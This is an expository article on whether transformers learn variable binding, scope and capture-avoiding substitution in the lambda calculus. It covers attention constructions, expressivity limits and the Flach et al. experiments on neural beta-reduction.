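# Do Transformers Learn the Rules of Formal Calculi? Variable Binding and Scope in Self-Attention

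## Bound variables, scope and substitution, and how attention works

A formal calculus is a system of expressions with exact rules for forming them and for what they mean or how they compute. Examples include first-order logic and the lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. The lambda calculus consists only of functions and their application to arguments, yet it can express anything a computer can compute, and programming languages such as Haskell and OCaml build on it. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It learns from examples by adjusting numerical weights, without anyone writing the rules of a calculus into it. Researchers have trained transformers on lambda terms, logical formulas and small programs, and their answers are often correct. Whether they produce those answers by following the rules is a separate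 question. Much of that question concerns variables, specifically which binder a name refers to and what must happen to the name when one expression is placed inside another.

### Terms, binders and scope

Selinger (2008), in *Lecture Notes on the Lambda Calculus*, gives the grammar of lambda terms: M, N ::= x | (M N) | (λx.M). A term is a variable, an application M N of a function M to an argument N, or an abstraction λx.M, which is the function that takes x and returns M. If we add numbers, λx.x² is the squaring function and (λx.x²) 5 evaluates to 25. Every function takes one argument at a time, so λx.λy.x takes x and returns a function that takes y and returns x. Logicians call this term K. Applications group to the left, so M N P means (M N) P, and the body of an abstraction extends as far to the right as possible.

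In λx.M, λx is a binder and M is its scope. An occurrence of x inside M is bound, and an occurrence with no enclosing binder for its name is free. The same letter can be free in one place and bound in another. In Selinger's example (λx.x y)(λy.y z), the y in the left half is free, while the y just before z is bound. Integrals and quantifiers bind variables in the same sense, as with the x in ∫x² dx and the x in "for all x".

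An inner binder may reuse an outer binder's name, which programmers call shadowing. An occurrence of a variable belongs to the innermost binder of its name that encloses it, so in λx.λx.x the last x refers to the inner λx. In λx.((λx.x) x) the final x belongs to the outer λx because it is outside the inner abstraction, even though the inner λx is nearer to it on the page.

The name of a bound variable carries no information, so λx.x and λy.y are the same function. Terms that differ only in the names of their bound variables are alpha-equivalent. λx.y and λx.z are not, because y and z are free there. Ciobâcă, Gratie and Rotariu (2026), in *The Formalization of two Computational Models in Dafny*, needed a program that decides alpha-equivalence. Their first approach, renaming one term step by step into the other, was too slow. The version they kept goes through both terms in parallel. For each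 term, it keeps a list of the binders passed so far, newest first. When it reaches a pair of variables, it looks up each name in the list for its term. The variables match if both names are first found at the same position, or if neither is found and the names are the same. Otherwise, the terms differ. Because the lookup takes the first match, it finds the innermost binder and so handles shadowing.

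### Substitution and capture

An application whose left part is an abstraction, (λx.M) N, is a redex, short for "reducible expression". One step of beta-reduction replaces it with M[N/x], which is M with N put for x. This looks like find-and-replace in a text editor, and on a great many terms find-and-replace gives the right answer. It goes wrong on this one:

(λx.λy.x) y

The function λx.λy.x takes an argument and returns a constant function that always yields that argument. Given the free variable y, it should return a function that ignores its input and yields y. Find-and-replace instead produces λy.y, the identity function, because the inner λy binds the substituted y. This error is called variable capture. Renaming the inner bound variable first avoids it. The function becomes λx.λz.x, and substituting y for x then gives λz.y.

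The error can change the result of a reduction. *Reduction Strategies in the Lambda Calculus* (2024) has the same redex as the first step in reducing K y S, where S is some other term. The answer is y with renaming, but it would be S with capture.

Selinger builds the renaming into the definition of substitution, which has six clauses:

1. x[N/x] = N.
2. y[N/x] = y, if y is a different variable from x.
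3. (M P)[N/x] = (M[N/x]) (P[N/x]).
4. (λx.M)[N/x] = λx.M.
5. (λy.M)[N/x] = λy.(M[N/x]), if y differs from x and is not free in N.
6. (λy.M)[N/x] = λy′.(M′[N/x]), if y differs from x but is free in N. Here y′ is a fresh variable, one not yet in use, and M′ is M with y renamed to y′.

Clauses 1 to 3 amount to find-and-replace. Clause 4 is the shadowing rule, which stops the substitution at λx.M because any x inside belongs to that inner binder. Clause 5 substitutes into the body when no free variable of the argument would be captured, and clause 6 renames the binder first when one would be. Clause 6 applies to the example above because the argument y is free and the body's binder is λy. It does not specify which fresh name to use, so the result is unique only up to alpha-equivalence. Ciobâcă and colleagues settle the choice by numbering their variables and taking one more than the highest number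 in use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) states the same precaution outside the definition, as a condition on beta-reduction. No variable free in N may become bound when N is substituted, and one renames variables until this holds. Predicate logic places the same condition on the step from "for all x, φ" to an instance of φ, so a learner of either calculus must avoid the same mistake.

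Many authors sidestep clauses 4 and 6 with what Selinger calls Barendregt's variable convention, the assumption that all bound variables have names different from one another and from every free variable. On paper this costs nothing, as every term is alpha-equivalent to one of that kind. For testing a neural network it matters a good deal. In a single step from a term that obeys the convention, neither clause ever comes into play, and find-and-replace is always right. The protection also wears off as reduction goes on:

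(λx.x x)(λy.λz.y z)
→ (λy.λz.y z)(λy.λz.y z)
→ λz.((λy.λz.y z) z)
→ λz.λw.z w

All names are distinct at the start. The first step copies the argument, so some names repeat, and at the last step find-and-replace would give λz.λz.z z, which is a different function from the correct result.

### Reduction to normal form

A term without a redex is in normal form. Some terms have no normal form. For example, (λx.x x)(λx.x x), called Ω, reduces to itself forever, and (λx.x x)(λy.y y y) keeps growing as it is reduced. When a term does have a normal form, the order of steps can decide whether reduction reaches it. In K I Ω, where I is the identity λx.x, always reducing the leftmost redex discards Ω and reaches I in two steps, while always reducing the rightmost redex reduces Ω forever. Normal-order evaluation always reduces the leftmost, outermost redex, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy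 cites the theorem that this strategy finds a normal form whenever one exists. A term's normal form is also unique up to the names of bound variables, so reduction has a well-defined answer.

### Writing terms without names

De Bruijn (1972), in *Lambda Calculus Notation with Nameless Dummies, a Tool for Automatic Formula Manipulation*, proposed dropping variable names. He replaced each occurrence of a variable with a number, now called a de Bruijn index, which counts the enclosing λs from the occurrence out to and including its binder. K becomes λ λ 2. Alpha-equivalent terms become the same string, and no two binders can clash. De Bruijn recommended the notation for computers and for proofs about the calculus, but did not claim much for its readability.

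Flach, Moreira and Lamb (2026), in *Towards a Neural Lambda Calculus*, combine these indices with prefix notation, which writes L for λ and puts an application sign @ in front of the two terms it joins, so that parentheses become unnecessary. Their term for the logical operation "and" looks like this:

| Notation | The term |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | λp.λq.(p q) p |
| Prefix | L p L q @ @ p q p |
| Prefix with de Bruijn indices | L L @ @ 2 1 2 |

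The indices only move the difficulty, though. One variable can have several numbers, as in λx.x (λy.x), which becomes λ 1 (λ 2). A free variable gets a number larger than the count of binders around it, which refers to an agreed list of free names. When an argument moves under a binder, 1 must be added to the number of each of its free variables. If y is the first name on the list, the capture example becomes (λ λ 2) 1. The argument goes under one λ, so its 1 becomes 2 and the result is λ 2, the nameless form of λz.y. Without the added 1, the result would be λ 1, which is λy.y, the same capture error as before.

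### What learning the rules would look like

Syntax here covers which strings are terms and which occurrence belongs to which binder. A network that has learned the syntax should accept L x L y x and reject L x @ y, which lacks an argument. It should also match every occurrence to its binder and distinguish alpha-equivalent pairs from other pairs. It should do all this with names that were never binders in its training data, with shadowed names, and with deeper nesting than in its training data. If it succeeds only on names or depths from training, it has learned something narrower than the rule.

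Semantics covers what a term reduces to and when two terms are equal, meaning that reduction steps, taken forwards or backwards, connect them. Evidence that a model has learned the semantics would be correct reducts, including on terms that need clauses 4 and 6, and outputs that stay the same, up to renaming, when the input's bound variables are renamed. Equality of lambda terms was the first problem that logicians proved undecidable, so no procedure, learned or programmed, can decide every case. A single beta-reduction step is a fairer test because a program can carry it out on any term.

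Scoring also has to allow for renamed bound variables. A network that outputs λw.y when the answer key has λz.y is right, but a character-by-character comparison would mark it wrong. De Bruijn indices avoid this problem.

Either kind of learning can occur without the other. A network could match every variable occurrence to its binder and still make mistakes in substitution. It could also produce correct reducts by find-and-replace, without tracking scope, on terms with no clashing names.

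### Self-attention

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the transformer in 2017. It first splits the input into tokens (for a lambda term, perhaps one per symbol) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The network keeps one vector per position, and each layer takes the current vectors as input and adds its output to them. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and later layers can use what earlier layers added to it.

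Self-attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of attention heads, and each head has three learned matrices. From the vector xᵢ at position i these matrices produce a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head then does the following for each position i:

- It takes the dot product of qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every position j and divides by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors. The division keeps the scores in a range where training works well.
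- It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and sum to 1.
- It outputs the average of the values vⱼ under those weights.

With the queries, keys and values stacked as rows of matrices Q, K and V, all of this fits in one formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their combined output to the residual stream. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its output to the stream. In models that generate text from left to right, a mask sets the attention weights on later positions to zero. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at a position into a probability for each possible next token.

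The attention formula itself does not depend on token order. Without a mask, shuffling the tokens just shuffles the output vectors in the same way. A model needs order to handle a calculus in which f x and x f are different terms, so transformers also receive position information. Some add a vector for each position to the token's vector at the start. Others rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score between two tokens also depends on their distance.

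Flach and colleagues chose the transformer for their experiments because beta-reduction has to find every occurrence of a variable, and attention can weigh all those positions at once. An attention head could also match a variable to its binder. Suppose a head's matrices make the query of a variable occurrence score 4 against any binder of the same name and 0 against everything else. The last x in L x L y x then puts 93 per cent of its attention weight on the x after the first L, so the head copies information mostly from the right binder.

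In L x L x x, two binders are named x. Each gets about 49 per cent of the attention, so the head returns a blend of the two. A bonus for nearness would fix this case but break λx.((λx.x) x) from above, where the last x belongs to the farther binder. To handle both terms, the head would need information about where the inner scope ends, which earlier layers would have to compute and write into the residual stream. Separately, the matrices might match any name with itself, or they might match only names that were common in training, and both would give the same results on familiar names.

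### Why the question is disputed

The debate over whether neural networks can learn formal rules predates the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining the mind by networks of simple units with weighted links. They defended what they called the Classical view, on which mental representations have parts that are themselves representations, and mental processes act on representations by virtue of their form. Their standard example is the inference from P&Q to P. P and Q are variables that any formula can replace, so the same rule applies to A&B and to (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F).

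In a simple network, by contrast, a unit labelled "A&B" might excite a unit labelled "A", but the first unit has no parts corresponding to the parts of its label. The link between them therefore does not enable the network to infer C from C&D. That inference needs its own link, which training will create only if the data contain the right correlations. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the point to binders. "Rover bites" entails "something bites" because the second formula has a bound variable where the first has a name, and a process can draw such inferences in general only if it is sensitive to that position.

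They also describe a problem with recording roles as a set of features. If "John loves Mary" is the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, then adding the features for "Bill hates Sally" gives the same set as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary", because nothing ties Mary to the loving. A network could have a feature for every combination, but then the number of features approaches the number of sentences. Lambda terms show the problem more simply, since λx.λy.x y and λy.λx.x y contain the same binders and the same occurrences and differ only in the order of the binders.

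Later writers most often took up Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument from systematicity. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". This is expected if thoughts have parts that can trade places. Otherwise it is a coincidence that someone has to build in. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that networks can manipulate symbols, since a network could implement a Turing machine, an idealised computer that works on symbols. They argued that such a network would be a way of building a Classical system rather than a rival to one.

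Connectionists disputed the premise. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed to numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so structure could hardly be what divided the two camps. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several later models, including Smolensky's tensor products, which bind a role to its filler by multiplying their vectors, and work by Pollack and by Chalmers, whose networks learned from examples to encode and transform structured expressions. Pollack's and Chalmers's networks matter most here, because a network may learn to separate variables from values without a designer building the separation in. The 1994 article reports that it was generally unclear whether such models met the challenge.

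Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the links in the networks they knew "are not generalized pointers", because a link always joined the same two units. An attention head computes its weights afresh for each input, and they can link a variable to its binder wherever the two appear, which is close to what a pointer does. The charge of "mere implementation" also loses its force when the question is whether a transformer has learned a calculus. It counted against connectionism in a debate about the human mind, but a transformer that came to implement Selinger's six clauses would have learned substitution.

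Their observation about learning applies here with less change. Training adjusts weights to fit the statistics of examples. If no example has clashing names, find-and-replace and capture-avoiding substitution give the same training error.

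## What attention can compute in principle

### A binding head built by hand

Choosing the numbers in an attention head by hand, instead of training them, shows how it could link a variable to its binder. Give every token's vector one slot per variable name, with a 1 in the slot for its own name. Suppose an earlier layer has marked each name that comes directly after an L, because that name belongs to a binder. Choose the query matrix so that the query of an occurrence of x has a 5 in the x slot, and the key matrix so that the key of a binder has a 1 in the slot of its name. The score is then 5 if the names match and 0 if they differ, leaving aside the division by √d. Tokens that are not binders get a large negative score and drop out. With four differently named binders in view, the right one receives

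e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) ≈ 0.98

of the attention. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, call exact matching "trivial" for a finite set of items, for just this reason.

A score of 5 is not enough for every term, though. With 100 differently named binders, the right one gets only 0.60 of the attention weight, and raising that to 0.98 takes a score of about 8.5. To keep the weight constant, the score must grow with the logarithm of the number of binders. Many theorems avoid this issue by assuming hard attention, where a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring position.

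Two binders with the same name still get equal scores, as in λx.λx.x. Adding a bonus of 4 to the later binder's score raises its share of the attention from 0.5 to 0.98. The bonus has to stay smaller than the score for a matching name, or a nearby binder with the wrong name would get more attention than the correct one.

With the bonus, the head still picks the wrong binder for the last x in λx.((λx.x) x), because it cannot tell that the inner scope has ended. Counting can supply this information. Write {x where the scope of a binder λx starts and } where it ends, and leave out all other parentheses. The term becomes {x {x x} x}, and the number of open scopes develops like this:

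| Token | {x | {x | x | } | x | } |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scopes open after it | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each x can now attend to the latest opening token with the same count. The first x, with count 2, attends to the inner binder, and the last x, with count 1, attends to the outer one.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, show how two layers can do this for strings of brackets. In the first layer, a head attends equally to all tokens so far, with value +1 for an opening bracket and −1 for a closing one. If variables count 0, the average at the last x above is (1 + 1 + 0 − 1 + 0)/5 = 1/5, which is the depth d divided by the position i. The denominator is a nuisance, because the same depth gives different averages at different positions. The rest of the layer therefore turns d/i into a point on a circle whose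 angle depends only on d. A head in the second layer, which the proof treats as hard attention, gives position j the score

20D² (**d**ᵢ · **d**ⱼ) + 2oⱼ + j/n

where **d**ᵢ and **d**ⱼ are the circle points, D is the greatest depth allowed, oⱼ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, and n is the length of the input. A wrong depth costs at least 2 points and so does a token that is not an opening bracket, while the position term never exceeds 1. Position therefore only breaks ties, in favour of the latest candidate.

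This finds the innermost open bracket, which may not be the one that binds the variable. In {x {y x}}, the occurrence of x has count 2, and the latest opening token with count 2 is {y, but x is bound by {x. Using one head per depth solves this. For any depth k up to the variable's own, the latest opening token with count k is still open, because if its scope had closed, a later opening token would have been needed to bring the count back up to k. Together, the heads therefore retrieve every binder whose scope contains the variable, and the feed-forward network selects the deepest one with the right name. This implements the lambda calculus binding rule, including shadowing, for terms with no more nested scopes than the layer has heads.

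The prefix notation of Flach and colleagues has no closing brackets, but counting works there as well. Each @ adds one to the number of terms still to come, and each variable occurrence subtracts one. A scope ends when this number first falls below its value at the binder.

### Limits on nesting

Hard attention alone cannot count, because each head picks out a single position. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) proves this for a fixed number of layers and heads, allowing any position information, any feed-forward function and weights of any size. The proof fixes a small fraction of the input symbols so that the first layer's heads attend to them and to only a bounded number of the other symbols. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends on at most c of the free symbols, where c does not grow with the input. In a long string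 whose first fifth is all opening brackets and whose last fifth is all closing ones, balance still depends on the brackets in between, nearly all of which the network ignores. The same argument rules out evaluating a long row of negations, because the result depends on every one.

Hahn proved a weaker result for ordinary soft attention. Swapping one symbol in an input of length n changes the final vector by at most C/n, where the constant C depends on the network's weights. On long inputs, the network therefore cannot give very different probabilities to two continuations when one early symbol decides between them. This limits the network's confidence but does not limit how often its best guess is right. Hahn explains that an equally strong theorem about accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

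Neither theorem rules out the counting construction above. It averages over many positions, which hard attention cannot do. Its averages for neighbouring depths differ by only 1/i, the shrinking influence in Hahn's lemma. But layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed size, can magnify this difference. Merrill and Sabharwal use the same method without a limit on depth. They normalise the vector (d/i, 1/i, −d/i, −1/i), which cancels i, so two normalised vectors have dot product 1 exactly when their counts are equal.

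If depth is capped at D, even hard attention is enough. Yao and colleagues constructed a network of D + 1 layers in which each bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on either side. The first layer matches the innermost pairs, and the next ignores those and matches the pairs around them. Both of their constructions need about log n bits per number. They proved that a hard-attention network with fewer bits fails even at depth 2, because it cannot give every position its own code. They justify the cap by natural language, where sentences embedded in the middle of other sentences rarely go more than three deep. Lambda terms have no similar limit, though the depth of the terms in any finite test set is bounded.

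### Following one variable to another

Finding a binder takes one lookup. If a program contains a = b and b = 7, the value of a takes two, and the second depends on the result of the first. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, studied this as function composition. A prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession, and the question is the profession of John's mother. They proved that one attention layer cannot always answer correctly if

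H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

where H is the number of heads, d the length of a head's output, p the number of bits per number and n the number of people.

The proof compares the number of bits the layer receives about people's professions with the number needed to specify them. At the question's position, each head outputs a weighted average, to which all the sentences about professions contribute only a vector of d numbers and one number for their total weight. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer receives H(d + 1)p bits about them. Specifying a list of n arbitrary professions, each chosen from n possible ones, takes n log₂ n bits. If H(d + 1)p is smaller than this, two different lists must give the layer the same bits, so it answers some question about one of them incorrectly. A head cannot select only the relevant sentence, because its query cannot yet depend on who John's mother is.

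For 12 heads with outputs of length 64 and 16-bit numbers, the bound takes effect at about 1,200 people. The guaranteed error is close to zero just past that point, and about 30 per cent at 10,000 people for random lists and questions. The theorem therefore doesn't explain a failure on a program with ten variables, although Peng and colleagues give anecdotal examples of language models failing on small problems too.

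A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can fetch the mother and the second can query with her name. Longer chains don't necessarily need one layer per link. If each assignment refers only to earlier ones, each layer can combine a variable's result from the previous layer with its target's, so the distance covered doubles with each layer and a chain of eight links takes about three layers. Some compositions don't allow this saving. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) model a left-to-right transformer as a row of players who exchange short messages, with one round per layer. They show that L layers of limited width fail at a particular composition of L functions.

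### Fixed depth and written-out steps

Transformers also have a more general limit because they use the same number of layers for every input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that transformers can solve only problems in TC⁰ if their numbers have about log n bits and their feed-forward networks need little memory. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size with "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Circuits with these gates can count, so the scope-finding procedure above is in TC⁰.

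The negative consequences are mostly conditional. Transformers cannot solve systems of linear equations exactly if TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Almost everyone believes that it is, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still list the question as open in August 2026. Merrill and Sabharwal also stress that their result concerns sufficiently long inputs and does not prevent a transformer from solving such problems on short ones. The bound is not loose, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that transformers can solve every problem in TC⁰ if their vectors may grow polynomially with the input.

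The theorem covers a transformer that answers at once. A model that writes intermediate text and reads it back, called a chain of thought, can do more, depending on how much it writes:

| Tokens written before the answer | What the transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Every pattern that a finite automaton can recognise, and nothing that needs much more than n² time |
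| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute |

The positive results in the middle rows come from Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), who assume attention that averages over all top-scoring positions and a slightly modified layer normalisation. To simulate a Turing machine, the network writes one token per machine step. To read the tape, it adds up the head's moves so far to get the current position, finds the latest earlier step at that position, and reads what the machine wrote there. Finding the latest binder of a given name is a similar task, so the same kind of lookup works for it. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 theorem by Jiang and colleagues for networks that can write any number of tokens, which covers ordinary softmax attention with about log n bits of precision.

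A transformer can also gain steps without generating text, by running the same layers repeatedly on its own vectors before it answers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought, using as many loops as the chain has steps.

### One reduction step and full normalisation

None of the theorems in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey is about substitution, but a single step of beta-reduction seems to need only counting and lookup. In prefix notation, the leftmost, outermost redex is the first @ directly followed by an L. Counting locates the end of the function's body and the end of the argument, and the scope-finding heads mark the occurrences to replace. Each symbol of the result comes from the old term or a copy of the argument, depending on the number of replacements before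 it and the argument's length. With de Bruijn indices, the only step left is to adjust some indices by counting binders. All of this should fit in TC⁰, so no known result rules out a fixed-depth transformer that computes any symbol of the next term in one pass.

Full normalisation is far harder, even in the simply typed lambda calculus. Every term in this calculus has a type, which is either a base type o or a function type A → B, and a function of type A → B accepts only arguments of type A. This excludes terms like Ω and ensures that every reduction ends, but reduction can still take a very long time. Let 2 stand for λf.λx.f (f x), which applies a function twice. The normal form of 2 2 applies a function four times. For 2 2 2 the number is 16, for 2 2 2 2 it is 65,536, and for 2 2 2 2 2 it is 2 to the power 65,536, which has 19,729 digits.

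Statman (1979), in *The typed λ-calculus is not elementary recursive*, proved that no algorithm avoids this growth in general, because deciding whether two closed typed terms are equal under beta-reduction is not elementary. A problem is elementary if a stack of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2^(2^n), bounds the time it takes to solve.

Nguyễn (2023), in *Simply typed convertibility is TOWER-complete even for safe lambda-terms*, explains where the height of the tower of exponentials comes from. The degree of a type is the height of its syntax tree, so o has degree 0 and o → o has degree 1. Reducing all the redexes of a term in parallel lowers their greatest degree by at least one, but can make the term exponentially larger. A term with redexes of degree at most d therefore reaches normal form within d rounds, and its size is bounded by a tower of d exponentials. Across all terms, d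 is unbounded. Nguyễn also proves that the problem is equally hard for terms whose normal form is either λx.λy.x or λx.λy.y, which stand for true and false, so the length of the normal form is not the main obstacle.

Everything in TC⁰ takes at most polynomial time, so no transformer of the kind Merrill and Sabharwal describe can normalise all simply typed terms in one pass. Unlike the result about linear equations, this does not depend on an unproved conjecture. A chain of thought does not help unless its length is non-elementary. The limit is not specific to attention, since any program that normalises all these terms needs non-elementary time. However, a program can run until it finishes, while a single pass ends after the last layer.

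If a network in an experiment outputs correct normal forms in one pass for some set of terms, it still cannot be following a procedure that works for all terms. It may have learned a correct procedure for short reductions, or something narrower. A network that learned to perform a single reduction step could reach any normal form by writing out each intermediate term, if it had enough room and made no mistakes.

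### Tensor products and attention as binding

So far a binding has been a link between two positions. Smolensky proposed in 1990 to store bindings inside a single object, as a sum of products:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Each rᵢ is a vector for a role, such as a variable, and each fᵢ is a vector for its filler, such as the variable's value. The tensor product f ⊗ r is the matrix whose entry in row a, column b is the a-th number of f times the b-th number of r.

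Take two variables x and y with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let their values have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1). Then

T = (1, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) + (3, 1) ⊗ (0, 1)

is the matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Multiplying it by x's role vector returns (1, 2), the value of x. This step is called unbinding. If x and y trade values, the rows become (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the matrix keeps track of which value belongs to which variable. Fodor and Pylyshyn's set of features for "John loves Mary" could not do that.

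Unbinding is exact only if the role vectors are at right angles. If y's role were (0.6, 0.8), unbinding x would give (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 1) = (2.8, 2.6), which mixes the two values. The number of entries in the matrix is the product of the two vector lengths, and storing one structure inside another multiplies the size again. Vector symbolic architectures, a later family of methods, combine role and filler into a vector of the same length as each, but the recovered filler is noisy.

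*Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) interprets transformers as approximate systems of this kind. Keys are roles, values are fillers, attention is a soft form of unbinding, and the residual stream is the sum that holds many bindings. The values of a program's variables would be a sum of products, one per variable. Under this interpretation, a language model confuses two variables when their roles overlap, much as in the example with (0.6, 0.8).

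Part of this is plain algebra. Without the softmax, a head with query q outputs

Σⱼ vⱼ (kⱼ · q) = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

which is exactly Smolensky's unbinding, with keys as roles and values as fillers. The softmax changes the weights and usually reduces the mixing. With the overlapping roles above and scores scaled up to 10 and 6, x's value gets 98 per cent of the weight. It is also true by definition that the residual stream is a sum.

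The rest of the correspondence is an analogy. A standard head never builds the matrix T, but keeps a separate key and value for every token, so its memory grows with the input. It adds a blend of values to the residual stream, without their keys. If two heads fetch the values of x and y, the sum preserves which value belongs to which variable only if the heads write in different directions. Their output matrices allow this, but the architecture doesn't enforce it. Dhayalkar names conditions under which the reading should hold, including nearly perpendicular keys and attention focused on few tokens, but leaves open when attention is equivalent to such an algebra. The paper proposes measurements, such as testing whether a probe can recover a filler from its role after someone inserts the pair into a network, but it is a conceptual synthesis and reports no such experiment.

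A formal calculus raises a further problem if the role is the variable's name. The term λx.λx.x then puts two fillers under one role, and unbinding returns their sum. The same tie made the hand-built head fail. The role would have to be the binder itself, but finding the right binder is the problem the tensor product was meant to help with.

### From existence to learning

The constructions in this section show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. A network that can represent the scope rule may still learn nearest-binder matching instead if that fits the training terms well enough. Kolaitis and Sengupta call relating such theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field. In experiments, transformers trained to simulate automata have learned shortcuts, while one trained on chains of variable assignments learned to follow the chains.

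Yao and colleagues tested the gap for brackets by training transformers on strings with eight types of bracket, up to 10 levels deep and up to 700 tokens long, then testing them on strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens. They compared three ways of giving the network position information: a single number proportional to the position, as in the proof, and two standard methods, learned position vectors and sine and cosine waves. With at least two layers, all three versions predicted closing brackets almost perfectly at the training lengths. On the longer strings, the version that used a single number stayed near-perfect, while the two standard versions got markedly worse.

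*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) studies which functions learned on short inputs would carry over to long ones under an idealised form of training. It guarantees this only for functions where the first half of an input of length n can influence the second half through O(log n) bits. Checking whether the two halves are identical needs far more bits, so the guarantee does not apply. A hand-built network can do this check easily by letting each symbol in the second half attend to its counterpart in the first. The same check tests whether two terms of equal length, written side by side with de Bruijn indices, are alpha-equivalent.

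## Transformers trained to reduce lambda terms

Flach and colleagues trained transformers on pairs of lambda terms, with the first term as input and its reduct as the target output. They hypothesized that a transformer can learn to perform one step of beta-reduction, and that it can learn to reduce a term all the way to its normal form. *A Neural Lambda Calculus* (Flach and Lamb, 2023), an earlier preprint, reported the same results and gives some details about the data that the 2026 journal article leaves out.

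### How the experiment worked

The network has a six-layer encoder that reads the input term and a six-layer decoder that writes the output one symbol at a time. The decoder's heads can attend to the encoder's vectors and to the symbols already written. Each vector has 1,024 numbers, and each layer has eight heads. Flach took these settings from a transformer that Lample and Charton trained in 2019 to integrate functions symbolically. Each training run took 12 to 30 hours on one graphics card, whose memory limited terms to 250 tokens.

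There were three kinds of terms. Random terms came from a generator with as few restrictions as possible. Closed Boolean terms encode expressions built from true, false and logical operators, and they have no free variables. Open Boolean terms encode similar expressions that do have free variables, such as "if true then w else z", which reduces to w. In this encoding true is λx.λy.x and false is λx.λy.y, so a truth value selects one of two arguments. "True and false" reduces in four steps:

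(λp.λq.(p q) p) true false
→ (λq.(true q) true) false
→ (true false) true
→ (λy.false) true
→ false

A fourth, mixed set combined the others in equal parts. Random terms were used only for the one-step task, because many of them have no normal form. Random terms averaged 127 tokens, compared with 98 for closed Boolean terms and 66 for open ones. Boolean terms took about 19 steps on average to reach normal form, and some took 100.

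Flach and colleagues wrote three versions of every dataset, one with de Bruijn indices, one with variables named in alphabetical order, and one with variables named in random order. This made 12 datasets for one-step reduction and nine for full reduction. Each had about a million pairs, of which about 10,000 were kept for testing. Flach and Lamb also deleted every pair whose reduction had required renaming a bound variable, so the data contain no case that tests capture avoidance. Each network trained on 2.5 million examples, about two and a half passes through its dataset.

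The table gives the percentage of test terms for which the output matched the expected string exactly:

| Task and terms | Alphabetical names | Random names | De Bruijn indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random | 88.89 | 69.30 | 67.84 |
| One step, closed Boolean | 99.73 | 98.10 | 98.16 |
| One step, open Boolean | 98.82 | 94.88 | 97.94 |
| One step, mixed | 92.88 | 88.52 | 87.93 |
| Full reduction, closed Boolean | 82.75 | 76.08 | 82.20 |
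| Full reduction, open Boolean | 97.70 | 80.92 | 97.02 |
| Full reduction, mixed | 97.63 | 76.58 | 89.99 |

### What the errors looked like

Flach and colleagues also measured how similar each output was to the expected string, based on the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. Average similarity was above 96 per cent for every network, and they concluded that even the wrong answers were very close to correct. But a single wrong character can change a term's meaning, as with L x L y x, which means true, and L x L y y, which means false.

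In the full reduction of closed terms, nearly all of the network's errors seem to be well-formed terms with the wrong truth value. With de Bruijn indices, the answer is always L L 2 for true or L L 1 for false. Each has five characters if spaces count, so giving the wrong one lowers the similarity from 100 to 80 per cent. The network was wrong on 17.8 per cent of the test terms. If every error were of this kind, average similarity would be 100 − 0.178 × 20 = 96.44 per cent, close to the reported 96.49.

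By the same kind of calculation, the average wrong answer in the one-step task on random terms with alphabetical names differs from the right one by about 1.5 per cent, or about four characters in a term of average length. A few wrong variable names would produce this figure, but so would a misplaced @ or a missing piece of an argument. Flach and colleagues left a closer analysis of the errors to future work.

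Small error rates add up when a network reaches a normal form by writing out every intermediate term. Flach and colleagues did not run any such chains, but at 99.73 per cent accuracy per step, a 19-step chain would be right about 95 per cent of the time, and at 88.89 per cent, about 11 per cent of the time. These estimates assume that errors are independent and that later terms are as easy as the first, which may be too generous. The one-step Boolean data start from the same terms as the full-reduction data, so they seem to cover only the first step of each reduction.

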